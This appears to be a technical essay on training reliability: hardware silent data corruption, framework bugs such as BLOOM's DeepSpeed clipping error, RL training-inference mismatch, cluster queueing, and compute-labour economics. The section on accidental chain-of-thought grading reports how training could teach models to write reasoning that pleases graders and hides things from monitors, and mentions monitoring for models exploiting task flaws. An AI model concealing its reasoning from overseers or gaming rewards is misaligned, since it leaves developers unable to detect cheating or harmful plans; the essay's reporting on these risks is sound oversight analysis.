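Each model in these experiments trained entirely on one faulty node, with no healthy copies to dilute the errors, so the results look worse than they would in a large training run. On the other hand, the pretraining runs were short, and the provider's tests had already caught every node in the study. Defects that pass those tests may behave differently.

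### Thousands of simulated faults

Simulation lets researchers study many more defects. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) used Nvidia's circuit design for the H100 to simulate what happens when part of the chip is permanently stuck at 0 or 1. They recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output and kept those that the chip's own protections would miss. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training small GPT-2 models with 124 million or 355 million parameters.

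The team completed 7,664 training runs. Each run had a fixed probability, between 0.1% and 100%, that the defective GPU would produce an error at any given step. The main measure was perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. Runs without faults differed by up to 1%, so the team counted a result as changed only if it fell outside that range.

The table shows results for the smaller model in three number formats. FP16 has the same number of bits as BF16 but divides them differently, and FP8 has only eight. The unchanged share is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

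| Format | Unchanged | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

These shares depend on how many runs the team assigned to each error rate, so they don't give the chance that a randomly chosen defective GPU would spoil a run. The comparison between formats is more useful. Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because its completed runs varied least, even though it crashed most often. That ranking makes sense if a lab worries more about bad models than lost time, because an FP8 run with a serious fault nearly always crashed instead of producing a worse model.

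Faults that occurred on 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared at rates of 5% and above, and was greater when the faults began early in training. Even with a fault at every step, the median FP16 model had a perplexity of 28.58, almost the same as the normal 28.54. But the worst 5% of these runs had a perplexity of 192 or more.

The harm also depended on which calculation the error affected. Errors in the gradients of the model's parameters did little harm, because averaging across GPUs diluted them and the optimizer smoothed them over several steps. Errors in the forward calculation, or in the gradients passed back between layers, were much more dangerous because they spread through other layers on the same GPU before any averaging. At high error rates, about 60% of runs with these errors crashed.

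Most training software checks the loss for invalid numbers and skips the update if it finds one. In the simulations, this check turned many crashes into brief spikes followed by recovery, but it missed errors that produced valid but wrong numbers. Some runs finished with a higher loss without producing any invalid numbers, while others had a normal loss curve but increasingly different parameters.

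Some models with normal perplexity also did worse on reading and language tests. This is a reason not to rely on the loss alone, but GPT-2 models of this size are weak at such tests, so part of the difference could be noise. It is also unclear how the results apply to a job on 16,000 GPUs, where a single error would have a smaller effect but the job would be more likely to include a defective chip.

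### How often labs notice corruption

Meta attributed six of the interruptions in Llama 3's 54 days of training to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated that silent data corruption affected Gemini's training every week or two. If the Llama 3 job used all 16,384 GPUs throughout, Meta's rate is one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 35 hours.

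These six events were only 1.4% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, but they are just the ones Meta detected, and the number it missed is unknown. Kokolis and colleagues remarked that silent data corruption rarely led to complaints from users of Meta's research clusters, which suggests that it isn't a common problem for researchers.

But researchers can only complain about errors they notice. On the faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues tested, a researcher watching the pretraining loss would have seen nothing wrong. The lack of complaints fits the finding that most corruption does little harm, but it is weak evidence about the rare cases that cause serious damage.

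### Bugs in the training software

Software causes more of the known silent errors than hardware does. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 errors from bug reports, forums and company accounts. Researchers' own code and training frameworks each caused 32% of them. Faults in hardware and drivers caused 12%, and errors in mathematical operations caused another 12%. The sample includes only errors that somebody eventually explained, so it probably underrepresents hardware faults, which are harder to reproduce.

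The best-documented case is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 A100 GPUs in 2022. Each layer of the model was spread over several GPUs, except for some small parts that every GPU in the group held in full. These copies should always have been identical. But a bug in DeepSpeed, a software library for training, applied gradient clipping to them only on the first GPU. Gradient clipping scales a gradient down if its overall size exceeds a limit *c*:

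*g* → *g* × min(1, *c*/‖*g*‖)

Whenever the gradient exceeded the limit, the first GPU made a smaller update than the others, and the copies moved further apart.

The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own version. The problem would have become obvious only when the team combined the pieces into a single model, either at the end of training or after a hardware failure forced them to rearrange the GPUs. The developers found it after 10 days while investigating another error. The cluster used about 92,000 GPU-hours in that time, but the team merged the copies without repeating all that work.

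Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. Other companies have had similar problems. Jiang and colleagues note in their slides that the developers of BloombergGPT, a financial language model, mistakenly applied weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, to all of the model's parameters.

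If a bug makes a framework handle one type of layer incorrectly, every model with that layer will look worse, and rerunning the experiment will give the same misleading result. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding such bugs, shows a faulty program whose loss and gradient curves stayed close to those of a correct one for many steps.

### Two programs, one model

In reinforcement learning, labs usually generate a model's attempts with one program, designed to produce text quickly, and train on them with another. Even when neither program has a bug and both use the same parameters, they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same next token, which is another source of error.

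One reason is that computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. The two programs divide calculations between GPUs differently, so they add in different orders. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different part of the network, which changes the result much more.

This matters because many reinforcement-learning methods assume that the model being trained produced the attempts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discrepancy for a token as the ratio

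*k* = *p*(training program) / *p*(generating program)

where *p* is the probability that each program gives the token, with the same parameters and the same preceding text. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.45, *k* is 0.9. Multiplying the token's effect on training by 0.9 corrects for the difference.

Small differences add up over a long attempt. Suppose the logarithm of *k* varies randomly from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1%. Over 10,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole attempt would typically differ by a factor of nearly three. Correcting whole attempts would give a few of them far more weight than the rest, so labs often correct each token separately and cap the ratio. This keeps training steadier, but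 it doesn't correct for differences in how likely the preceding text was.

Asynchronous training adds a second discrepancy, because some attempts come from an older version of the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two. The discrepancy from older parameters grows with the size of the updates, while the one from rounding stays roughly constant during training. An engineer who treats them as one problem could spend weeks reducing the delay between generation and training when the cause is a calculation in the wrong number format.

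*FP8-RL* (2026) reports that the mismatch can destabilize training or make it collapse, and describes a case in which correcting the arithmetic changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues argued that rounding in BF16 was a root cause of the mismatch, and found that using FP16 in both programs substantially reduced the divergence. FP16 has three more bits for a number's digits, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. A lab that had tried a new learning method only in BF16 might have rejected it because of instability caused by the number format.

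Switching to FP16 may have a drawback, though. In the LLM-PRISM simulations, FP16 runs were the most likely to continue after a hardware fault but produce a worse model. Those simulations covered small-scale pretraining, so it is unclear whether the same drawback applies to reinforcement learning.

### Training on the wrong signal

Even if every calculation is correct, a model can learn something its developers didn't intend. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their training systems had accidentally graded models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

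Developers monitor a model's reasoning for signs that the model is cheating or planning something harmful, and they often try to grade only the answer or actions that follow. If a grader sees the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader, which makes it less useful as a warning.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

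The company doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one somewhat reassuring test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and it still solved mathematics problems as well as before, so it wasn't hiding useful information in its exact wording. But the test doesn't show whether the model had learned to leave out things a grader might dislike. The most direct way to find out would be to retrain the model without the error and compare the two, which would be extremely expensive.

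According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, an earlier error of this kind had exposed the reasoning in far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding that error.

OpenAI described its own incidents in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* and found no clear sign that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. GPT-5.5 was not among the affected models. An outside reviewer broadly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about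 deploying the affected models.

Anthropic checks its training tasks before using them and monitors the model's behaviour during training. In a test on known examples of models exploiting flaws in their tasks, the monitoring reliably flagged about 90% of them. But a grader that receives the wrong text may cause neither bad tasks nor bad behaviour, so these checks could miss it. A simpler test would be to put a distinctive phrase in a sample chain of thought and confirm that it never reaches the grader.

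### What it costs to check

The most thorough protection against silent data corruption is to do every calculation twice on different machines, but this doubles the computing. Checksums require much less computing. If *A* and *B* are matrices and *C* = *AB*, then adding up the rows of *A* and multiplying the result by *B* should give the same numbers as adding up the rows of *C*. This adds only one row to a calculation that may have thousands. But when Ma and colleagues tried it on the faulty nodes, it didn't detect errors reliably. One likely difficulty is that rounding also makes the two results differ, so small errors are hard to distinguish from rounding.

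One recommended way to detect these faults is to recalculate a sample of the work. A job with *N* copies of the model would run one extra copy, which repeats the work of a different regular copy at each step and compares the gradients. With 128 copies, this increases the computing required by 0.8%. Google did something similar for Gemini by running corruption checks on its hot spares.

This method can take a long time to find an occasional fault. If a defect causes an error in a fraction *r* of steps and the extra copy chooses its target at random from *N* copies, the average wait is *N*/*r* steps. With 128 copies, a GPU that is wrong at every step would be caught after about 128 steps. One that is wrong at 5% of steps, the rate at which damage appeared in LLM-PRISM, would take about 2,560. At 10 seconds per step, that is about seven hours, during which all 128 copies keep receiving its errors.

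Another approach, tested by Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, is to repeat the latest training step only when a detector flags its update as suspicious. If the detector flagged one step in 200, repeating those steps would add 0.5% to the computing, plus whatever the detector uses. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it can't help with errors that leave no visible sign.

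Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that errors in one part of the attention calculation had particularly lasting effects, so their system calculates that part twice and monitors other parts for unusual values. In tests with simulated faults, models of about 1 billion parameters trained almost normally, and the protection slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

Even the lower figure, 1.65%, amounts to about 21 hours of the whole cluster's time over Llama 3's 54-day run, or 3.6 hours for each of the six events that Meta detected. The protection would therefore be worth using if it saved more than 3.6 hours per event, or if it caught a serious error that Meta would otherwise have missed.

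Software bugs need different checks, because repeating a calculation with the same faulty program gives the same wrong result. Jiang and colleagues' tool, TrainCheck, looks for violations of invariants, which are rules that should always hold during training. For BLOOM, one such rule would be that copies of the same parameters must stay equal. TrainCheck learns the rules, and when each one applies, from sample programs that work correctly. It then records only the information needed to check them, which keeps the overhead low.

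In tests, TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors within a single training step. Existing methods caught only two, according to the University of Michigan (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular software. The tests covered only errors that the team could reproduce and that broke a definite rule, so the detection rate would probably be lower for problems such as a badly chosen setting.

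A lab can also check its software before a long run starts. TTrace compares intermediate results from the distributed program with those from a trusted version, and calculates how much of the difference could come from rounding. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed TrainVerify, which uses mathematical proof to check that the plan for dividing a model between GPUs is equivalent to the original model. Verifying the plan can't detect a defective chip, so a lab would still need checks during training.

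For small experiments, the simplest defence is to repeat them with different random seeds, but the cost rises quickly. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *σ*, the uncertainty in the difference between two designs, each tested *n* times, is

*σ* × √(2/*n*)

Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many runs. Testing two designs with five seeds each, at the size of SmolLM3's small tests, would take 2,880 GPU-hours, compared with 576 for one seed each. That is reasonable for an important choice, but would be a lot for each of 100 experiments.

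How a lab repeats an experiment also determines which faults it can find. Repeating it with different seeds on different machines shows whether the result depends on luck or on one bad GPU. Running the same seed on two machines is a more sensitive hardware test, provided the software always performs operations in the same order. Neither method would have exposed the seeding error in SmolLM3, because the error was in the software and the repeated runs would have used the same code.

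## Queues, preemption and failed experiments on shared clusters

Repeating an experiment to check its result adds jobs to the cluster's queue. Most researchers share that queue with much larger jobs, so a fault in another team's training run can delay or stop their experiment.

### What runs on a research cluster, and how it ends

Researchers submitted about 7,200 jobs a day to RSC-1, the larger of Meta's two research clusters. On both clusters, over 90% of jobs fit on one server, but they used less than 10% of GPU time. More than 40% of RSC-1's jobs used a single GPU, to develop code or evaluate a model. Jobs on 256 or more GPUs used 66% of RSC-1's GPU time.

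According to Kokolis and colleagues, 60% of RSC-1's jobs completed and 24% ended with a program error. Another 10% were preempted, meaning the scheduler stopped them to give their machines to higher-priority jobs. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of runtime.

Most of that runtime wasn't lost. If a job on 2,048 GPUs runs for 20 hours and then a node fails, all 40,960 GPU-hours count towards the 18.7%. With hourly checkpoints, the job repeats only about half an hour of work, or 1,024 GPU-hours.

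Older and newer records also show many jobs ending early. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs on Philly, a Microsoft service for training models. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) follows 7,399 jobs from 12 departments on a 319-GPU cluster at Princeton. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to adapt language models to medicine.

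| Cluster | Data from | How jobs ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Philly | 2017 | about 30% killed by users or unsuccessful |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2023 | about 40% failed |
| Meta RSC-1 | 2023–24 | 24% program error, 10% preempted |
| Princeton | 2024 | 34% reached their time limit, 3% failed |
| SAKURAONE | 2025 | 17% failed, using 0.3% of GPU time |

These shares can't be compared as failure rates. Some of the Princeton jobs that ran out of time were interactive sessions, and others saved checkpoints and always ran to the limit. On SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time, but some of them may have been successful experiments. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often set a high maximum number of steps and stop a run once it has converged or clearly isn't making progress.

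The Shanghai records show most clearly why jobs fail. Infrastructure problems caused 11% of the 2,575 failures listed in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, but accounted for 82% of the GPU time used by failed jobs. Errors in researchers' scripts caused 73% of failures and accounted for about 3% of that time. The most common was a type error, in which a program applies an operation to the wrong kind of data. Half of these jobs failed within 20 seconds.

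A job that fails after 20 seconds uses almost no GPU time, but the researcher who submitted it may have waited much longer for it to start. At Princeton, the median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. A typing mistake in a multi-GPU job can therefore set a researcher back by days, because the corrected job has to queue again.

Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern of early programming errors on Philly. They suggested running each new job on a small pool of servers, or even one GPU, before sending it to the main cluster. This would catch most simple mistakes, though not faults that appear only when many machines work together.

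### How one failure stops other jobs

On Meta's research clusters, each project had a quota of GPUs, and the scheduler ranked jobs by factors such as the project's allocation and how long the job had waited. Large jobs tended to have high priority. The scheduler could preempt a job only after it had run for two hours, so that small jobs could make some progress.

If a node fails while running a large job, the scheduler removes the node and returns the job to the front of the queue because it has high priority. If too few machines are free, the scheduler stops lower-priority jobs to make room. Those jobs go back in the queue and lose some of their work.

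Replacing one broken node can disturb many other jobs, even though the large job has just released all its healthy machines. One likely reason is that waiting jobs start on those machines before the large job returns. The two-hour rule then protects these new jobs, so the scheduler has to take machines from jobs that have been running longer.

Preemption does the most damage when a job keeps crashing and restarting. One 1,024-GPU job that failed and restarted 35 times caused 548 preemptions, affecting over 7,000 GPUs. Each restart stopped about 16 other jobs on average, and those jobs used about 13 GPUs each if the 7,000 is a total across all the preemptions. If each GPU lost half an hour of work, the other jobs lost about 3,500 GPU-hours, enough for 12 of the small tests that Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3.

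Kokolis and colleagues estimate that these second-order preemptions account for 16% of the computing lost to hardware failures on RSC-1. The estimate assumes that every job saved a checkpoint once an hour and so lost half an hour on average. That interval was typical of the larger jobs, but small experiments may not save checkpoints at all. A preempted job without checkpoints would have lost at least two hours, four times as much. If none of the preempted jobs had checkpoints, preemptions would account for at least 43% of the loss.

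The estimate also leaves out fragmentation, in which free GPUs are spread across too many servers for a waiting job to use them. The true share on RSC-1 is therefore probably higher than 16%. On RSC-2, which had fewer failures and smaller jobs, the total loss was about a tenth as large.

### Why a small loss of capacity can mean a long wait

Failures also lengthen the queue for jobs that they don't stop, by reducing the capacity available. The simplest model of a queue treats the cluster as one machine that runs one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length. The average delay before a job starts is then

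delay = *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *S* is the average running time of a job and *ρ* is the load, the share of capacity that the jobs need. At a load of 85%, a job waits for 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 times the average running time.

If the cluster loses 5% of its capacity, the same jobs need 0.85/0.95, or 89.5%, of what remains, and the delay rises by half, to 8.5 times the running time. This happens because delay depends on spare capacity, which has fallen from 15% of the original cluster to 10%. The effect is much weaker on a quiet cluster and much stronger on a nearly full one.

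| Load before the loss | Delay before, in running times | Delay after losing 5% of capacity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 8.5 | 50% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 18.0 | 100% |
| 94% | 15.7 | 94.0 | 500% |

Meta's two clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilization, and Kokolis and colleagues report that any downtime led to excessive queueing. If a cluster at 85% load stops completely for an hour, the new work that piles up would take the full cluster 0.85 hours to run. Once the cluster restarts, it has only its spare 15% of capacity to clear that backlog, which takes 5.7 hours.

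### How real queues depart from the model

A real cluster runs many jobs at once, which shortens the wait. With 100 machines at 85% load, each running one job at a time, the average delay in queueing theory is under 1% of a job's running time, because machines become free often. Losing five machines raises the delay to about 2%. This is a larger relative increase than in the simple model, but few researchers would notice it. Long waits on large clusters must therefore have other causes as well.

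A job on several GPUs may have to wait because it needs all of them at the same time, preferably close together. Philly's scheduler spent two to three minutes collecting nearby GPUs for a job. If it couldn't find enough, it released them and tried again later, and after several failures it accepted GPUs that were further apart. Jeon and colleagues separated delays due to a group's quota from delays due to fragmentation. Fragmentation caused 59% of the delays for jobs on two to four GPUs and 98% for jobs on more than eight.

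Giving large jobs priority can reverse this disadvantage. RSC-1's largest jobs waited less than average. At the Shanghai lab, evaluations queued longest. They made up 92.9% of the jobs on one of its clusters but used only 0.8% of that cluster's GPU time, so their delays had little to do with how much computing they needed.

Researchers also create queues by submitting many jobs together, for example to try a range of settings. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) studied two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. It defined a burst as jobs of the same size that one user sent to the same group of machines within five minutes. For more than 40% of jobs, the wait closely followed the job's position in its burst (correlation above 0.8).

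After removing these bursts, Garénaux and Bodin compared jobs that waited more than 45 seconds with those that didn't. On one group of older GPUs in October 2025, the jobs that waited arrived when an average of 89% of capacity was in use, compared with 61% for the others, which fits the simple model. On the H100s the figures were 92% and 91%, and on the machines without GPUs the jobs that waited arrived at slightly quieter times. Load therefore explains the waits on the older GPUs well but hardly explains those on the other machines. Jean Zay serves many sciences, so an AI lab's queue may behave differently.

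Finally, jobs can reserve all of a cluster's GPUs and leave much of their capacity unused. At Princeton, jobs waited for hours or days while the GPUs used only 29% of their computing capacity on average. Each job reserved whole GPUs, and half of the jobs used less than 5% of the computing units in the GPUs they reserved. The load in the formula is the share of GPUs that jobs have reserved, so a researcher who holds an idle GPU lengthens the queue as much as one who uses it fully.

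### Retries and researchers' time

Published records show how long machines wait for a restart but rarely how long people spend diagnosing the problem. The Shanghai lab recorded the time between a failure and the next start. After an error in the fast links between GPUs, the median was 12 seconds and the mean was 96 minutes. After a network error, the median was 7 minutes and the mean was nearly ten hours. Most jobs restarted quickly, but a few waited much longer, perhaps because nobody was at work or engineers had to replace a part.

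The lab later automated much of the diagnosis. Its system removes routine messages from the logs and compares the rest with known errors. If nothing matches, a language model searches for the cause, classifies the failure as a user or infrastructure error, and suggests a remedy. The developers estimate that this cut manual intervention by around 90%, though they say they didn't assess the reduction rigorously.

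Automatic restarts avoid the wait for a person, but they don't repair anything. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the two approaches on a cluster of 63 nodes with 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs. Over 73 days, the cluster mainly trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 60 nodes at a time.

When a job failed, the software could restart it after about ten minutes and keep trying. Lablup calls each such series a chain. Of 12 chains, 4 got training going again (33.3%), while 13 of the 104 sessions that people started by hand reached training (12.5%). Lablup concludes that automatic retries did 2.7 times as well.

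That comparison isn't fair, because a chain had several attempts and a manual session had one. The 12 chains contained 61 retries. If one retry worked in each successful chain, 4 of the 61 succeeded, or 6.6%, which is about half the manual rate. One chain failed 30 times and accounts for nearly half of the retries. Without it, the rate is 4 out of 31, or 12.9%, almost the same as for manual sessions. The sample is also small, and 4 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 65%.

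The advantage of automatic retries may be their consistent timing. They started about 11 minutes after a failure at any hour of the day. People usually restarted a job within 2 minutes, but sometimes took up to 7 hours. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when an automatic retry restored training and 3.3 hours when a person did, although the first figure comes from only four cases.

Retrying a job under the same conditions is wasteful unless the fault is temporary. Most of the failed chains had software or network problems that no restart could fix. In one case, engineers had replaced some hardware without renewing its software licences, so the job couldn't get its 60 nodes and kept failing for hours.

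Lablup estimates that the failed chains wasted about 35 GPU-hours, but also gives the loss as 2.7% of total training time. The two figures agree only if the first means 35 hours of the whole 480-GPU job, or about 16,800 GPU-hours. Lablup recommends increasing the wait after each failed retry and choosing the response by error code, so that a job whose GPU has dropped out of its server stops retrying and alerts an operator.

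Some labs now let AI agents run experiments, which could save researchers' time but adds another source of waste. *ComputeWise* (2026) examined 148 runs in which agents carried out research tasks on several GPUs. The agents used 52% of the GPU time for work the task needed and 22% for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. Often one GPU finished its last job and sat idle until another finished. The tasks were chosen because agents wasted GPU time on them even with a hint and a scheduler, so ordinary research should show less waste.

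### Large runs or small experiments

On Lablup's cluster, one minute of downtime for the 60-node job wasted as much GPU time as a single-node experiment uses in an hour. The cluster had only three spare nodes, and operators often ran single-node sessions on them. Lablup therefore suggests preempting those sessions when the large job needs a replacement node. Shortening the downtime by even a few minutes would save more computing than the small jobs are likely to lose.

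Preemption also avoids leaving GPUs idle while a large job waits for enough of them. Suppose a new job needs 1,024 GPUs, and the scheduler holds each one as it becomes free over the next 10 hours. The GPUs sit idle for 5 hours on average, which wastes 5,120 GPU-hours. If the scheduler instead preempts jobs that save hourly checkpoints, those jobs lose about 512 GPU-hours of work in total, plus the time to restart.

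A scheduler can reduce the first kind of waste by fitting short jobs into the gaps, but it needs accurate estimates of how long they will run. At Princeton, only about 20% of the running times researchers requested were within a factor of two of the actual time.

Large runs also tend to use their chips more fully. On SAKURAONE, median GPU utilization was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes and 23.4% for single-node jobs. Small jobs often prepare data or evaluate models, and spend much of their time waiting for storage or CPUs. Low utilization is a reason to run them on fewer or cheaper chips, but a poor reason to delay them, because utilization doesn't measure how useful the result is.

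The case for protecting small experiments is that it takes little GPU time. On the Shanghai cluster where evaluations used 0.8% of GPU time, doubling their share would have taken less than 1% of pretraining's time, and developers would have learned sooner whether a run was going well. But a reserved pool would sometimes sit idle, because evaluations arrive in bursts after each checkpoint.

The Shanghai lab sped up its evaluations without adding machines. In one coding test, the GPU generated text for only about half of the job. The rest of the time, it waited for the model to load or for CPUs to check the answers. The lab's engineers loaded the model once per node and moved the checking to separate jobs without GPUs. A set of 63 evaluations then finished 1.3 times as fast on one node and 1.8 times as fast on four.

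Small experiments may also get the worst machines. Lablup's operators kept suspect nodes out of the 60-node job by assigning single-node sessions to them, and three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. If researchers used those sessions for real experiments, they were working on machines that operators suspected of being slow or faulty. Using suspect nodes this way avoids wasting their capacity, but they are a poor choice for comparing the speed of two designs or running any test whose result matters.

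On balance, the evidence favours giving large runs priority, with limits on how much they can take from other jobs. The easiest limit to impose would be a cap on automatic restarts. If the job that restarted 35 times had been capped at three restarts, and each had caused the same number of preemptions, it would have preempted about 47 jobs instead of 548. Saving a checkpoint just before preemption would reduce the damage further, and a small pool for short jobs would let researchers catch simple mistakes without waiting behind a training run. The right size for that pool depends on how much faster answers are worth to the lab, which GPU-hours don't measure.

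## How lost computing time affects the pace of research

A lab that loses 10% of its computing time may lose less than 10% of its research output, because its researchers can plan experiments more carefully, drop the least promising ones or test ideas on smaller models. How much this helps depends on how well researchers' effort can replace computing.

### Researchers and computing in one formula

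Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research. Let *K* be a lab's research computing and *L* its researchers' labour, each divided by its present amount, so that both start at 1. The lab's total research effort is then

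*R* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The weight *γ* is computing's share. At present amounts, 1% more computing adds about *γ*% to research effort. The parameter *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing to labour by *σ*%. Computing and labour are called substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

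Suppose computing's share is one half and the lab loses 10% of its computing.

If the two inputs are very close substitutes, the formula approaches *R* = *K*/2 + *L*/2. Effort falls by 5%, to 0.95, and the lab could make up for the loss with 10% more labour.

If *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, which is *R* = √(*K* × *L*) when the share is one half. Effort falls by 5.1%, to √0.9, or 0.949. Making up for the loss would take 11% more labour.

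If the inputs are strict complements, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, and *R* is whichever of *K* and *L* is smaller. When computing is scarce, *R* falls by the full 10%, and extra labour does not help. If labour were the scarce input, some of the computing would be going unused, and losing that unused portion would not reduce *R*.

The table adds two values in between and two larger changes.

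| *σ* | Effort lost with 10% less computing | Effort lost with 50% less computing | Effort lost with 10% less computing, after labour grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (close substitutes) | 5.0% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 5.1% | 29% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 33% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 46% | 10.0% |
| 0 (strict complements) | 10% | 50% | 10% |

For a 10% loss of computing time, the elasticity *σ* hardly matters unless it is close to zero, and computing's share matters much more. The elasticity becomes important when the balance between the inputs changes a lot, for example if AI agents multiply the labour available. Most economists who study *σ* in AI labs are interested in it because of that possibility.

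### Estimates from AI labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If labs minimize their costs, the production function implies that

ln(*K*/*L*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *w* is the wage, *r* is the price of computing, and *K* and *L* are now actual amounts. With an elasticity of 2, for instance, halving the relative price of computing would quadruple the computing used per researcher. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and found an elasticity of 2.58. That would make computing and labour fairly close substitutes.

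They then replaced computing in the model with the number of experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest models. This reversed the result. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inputs looked like strict complements.

The results differ because computing became cheaper while models grew. If the price of computing halves but the largest models need eight times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs four times as much. Labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the input is computing, they seem to have switched to it as it got cheaper, but if the input is full-size experiments, they spent more because they couldn't do without something that had become more expensive.

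Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used to train models, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments at the same level for every lab and year, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why that version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data. The baseline estimate changes with the data and method, falling to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

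Newer work hasn't produced a better estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the question to future research.

How much lost computing time slows research probably depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats this as a central disagreement in the debate over whether AI systems could rapidly improve their own software. A lab short of computing can shrink its experiments if small tests are reliable, but careful thought can't replace a full-size run when an idea shows its value only at that size. Forethought's *Will Compute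 Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can replace computing more easily in AI research than estimates from other industries suggest, but its argument concerns enormous increases in labour rather than small losses of computing.

### What spending implies

A lab's budget gives another estimate of computing's share. A lab that spends its money well buys computing and labour until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals *γ*. If the lab misjudges its needs, the share still reflects what its managers believe.

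Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate computing's share of OpenAI's spending on staff and research. The company's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, which puts the share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average, 67%.

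With the Cobb–Douglas function and a computing share of 67%, losing 10% of computing reduces research effort by 6.8%. Shares from 59% to 75% give losses of 6.0% to 7.6%. If the inputs are strict complements and computing is scarce, the loss is 10% whatever the budget. The uncertainty about *σ* therefore leaves a fairly narrow range of estimates.

Whitfill and Wu assume that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *R*^*λ*, where *R* is research effort and *λ* is at most 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. A lab with 6.8% less effort would need about 27 extra days to make a year's worth of progress if *λ* is 1, and about 13 if *λ* is 0.5.

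### Where the computing goes

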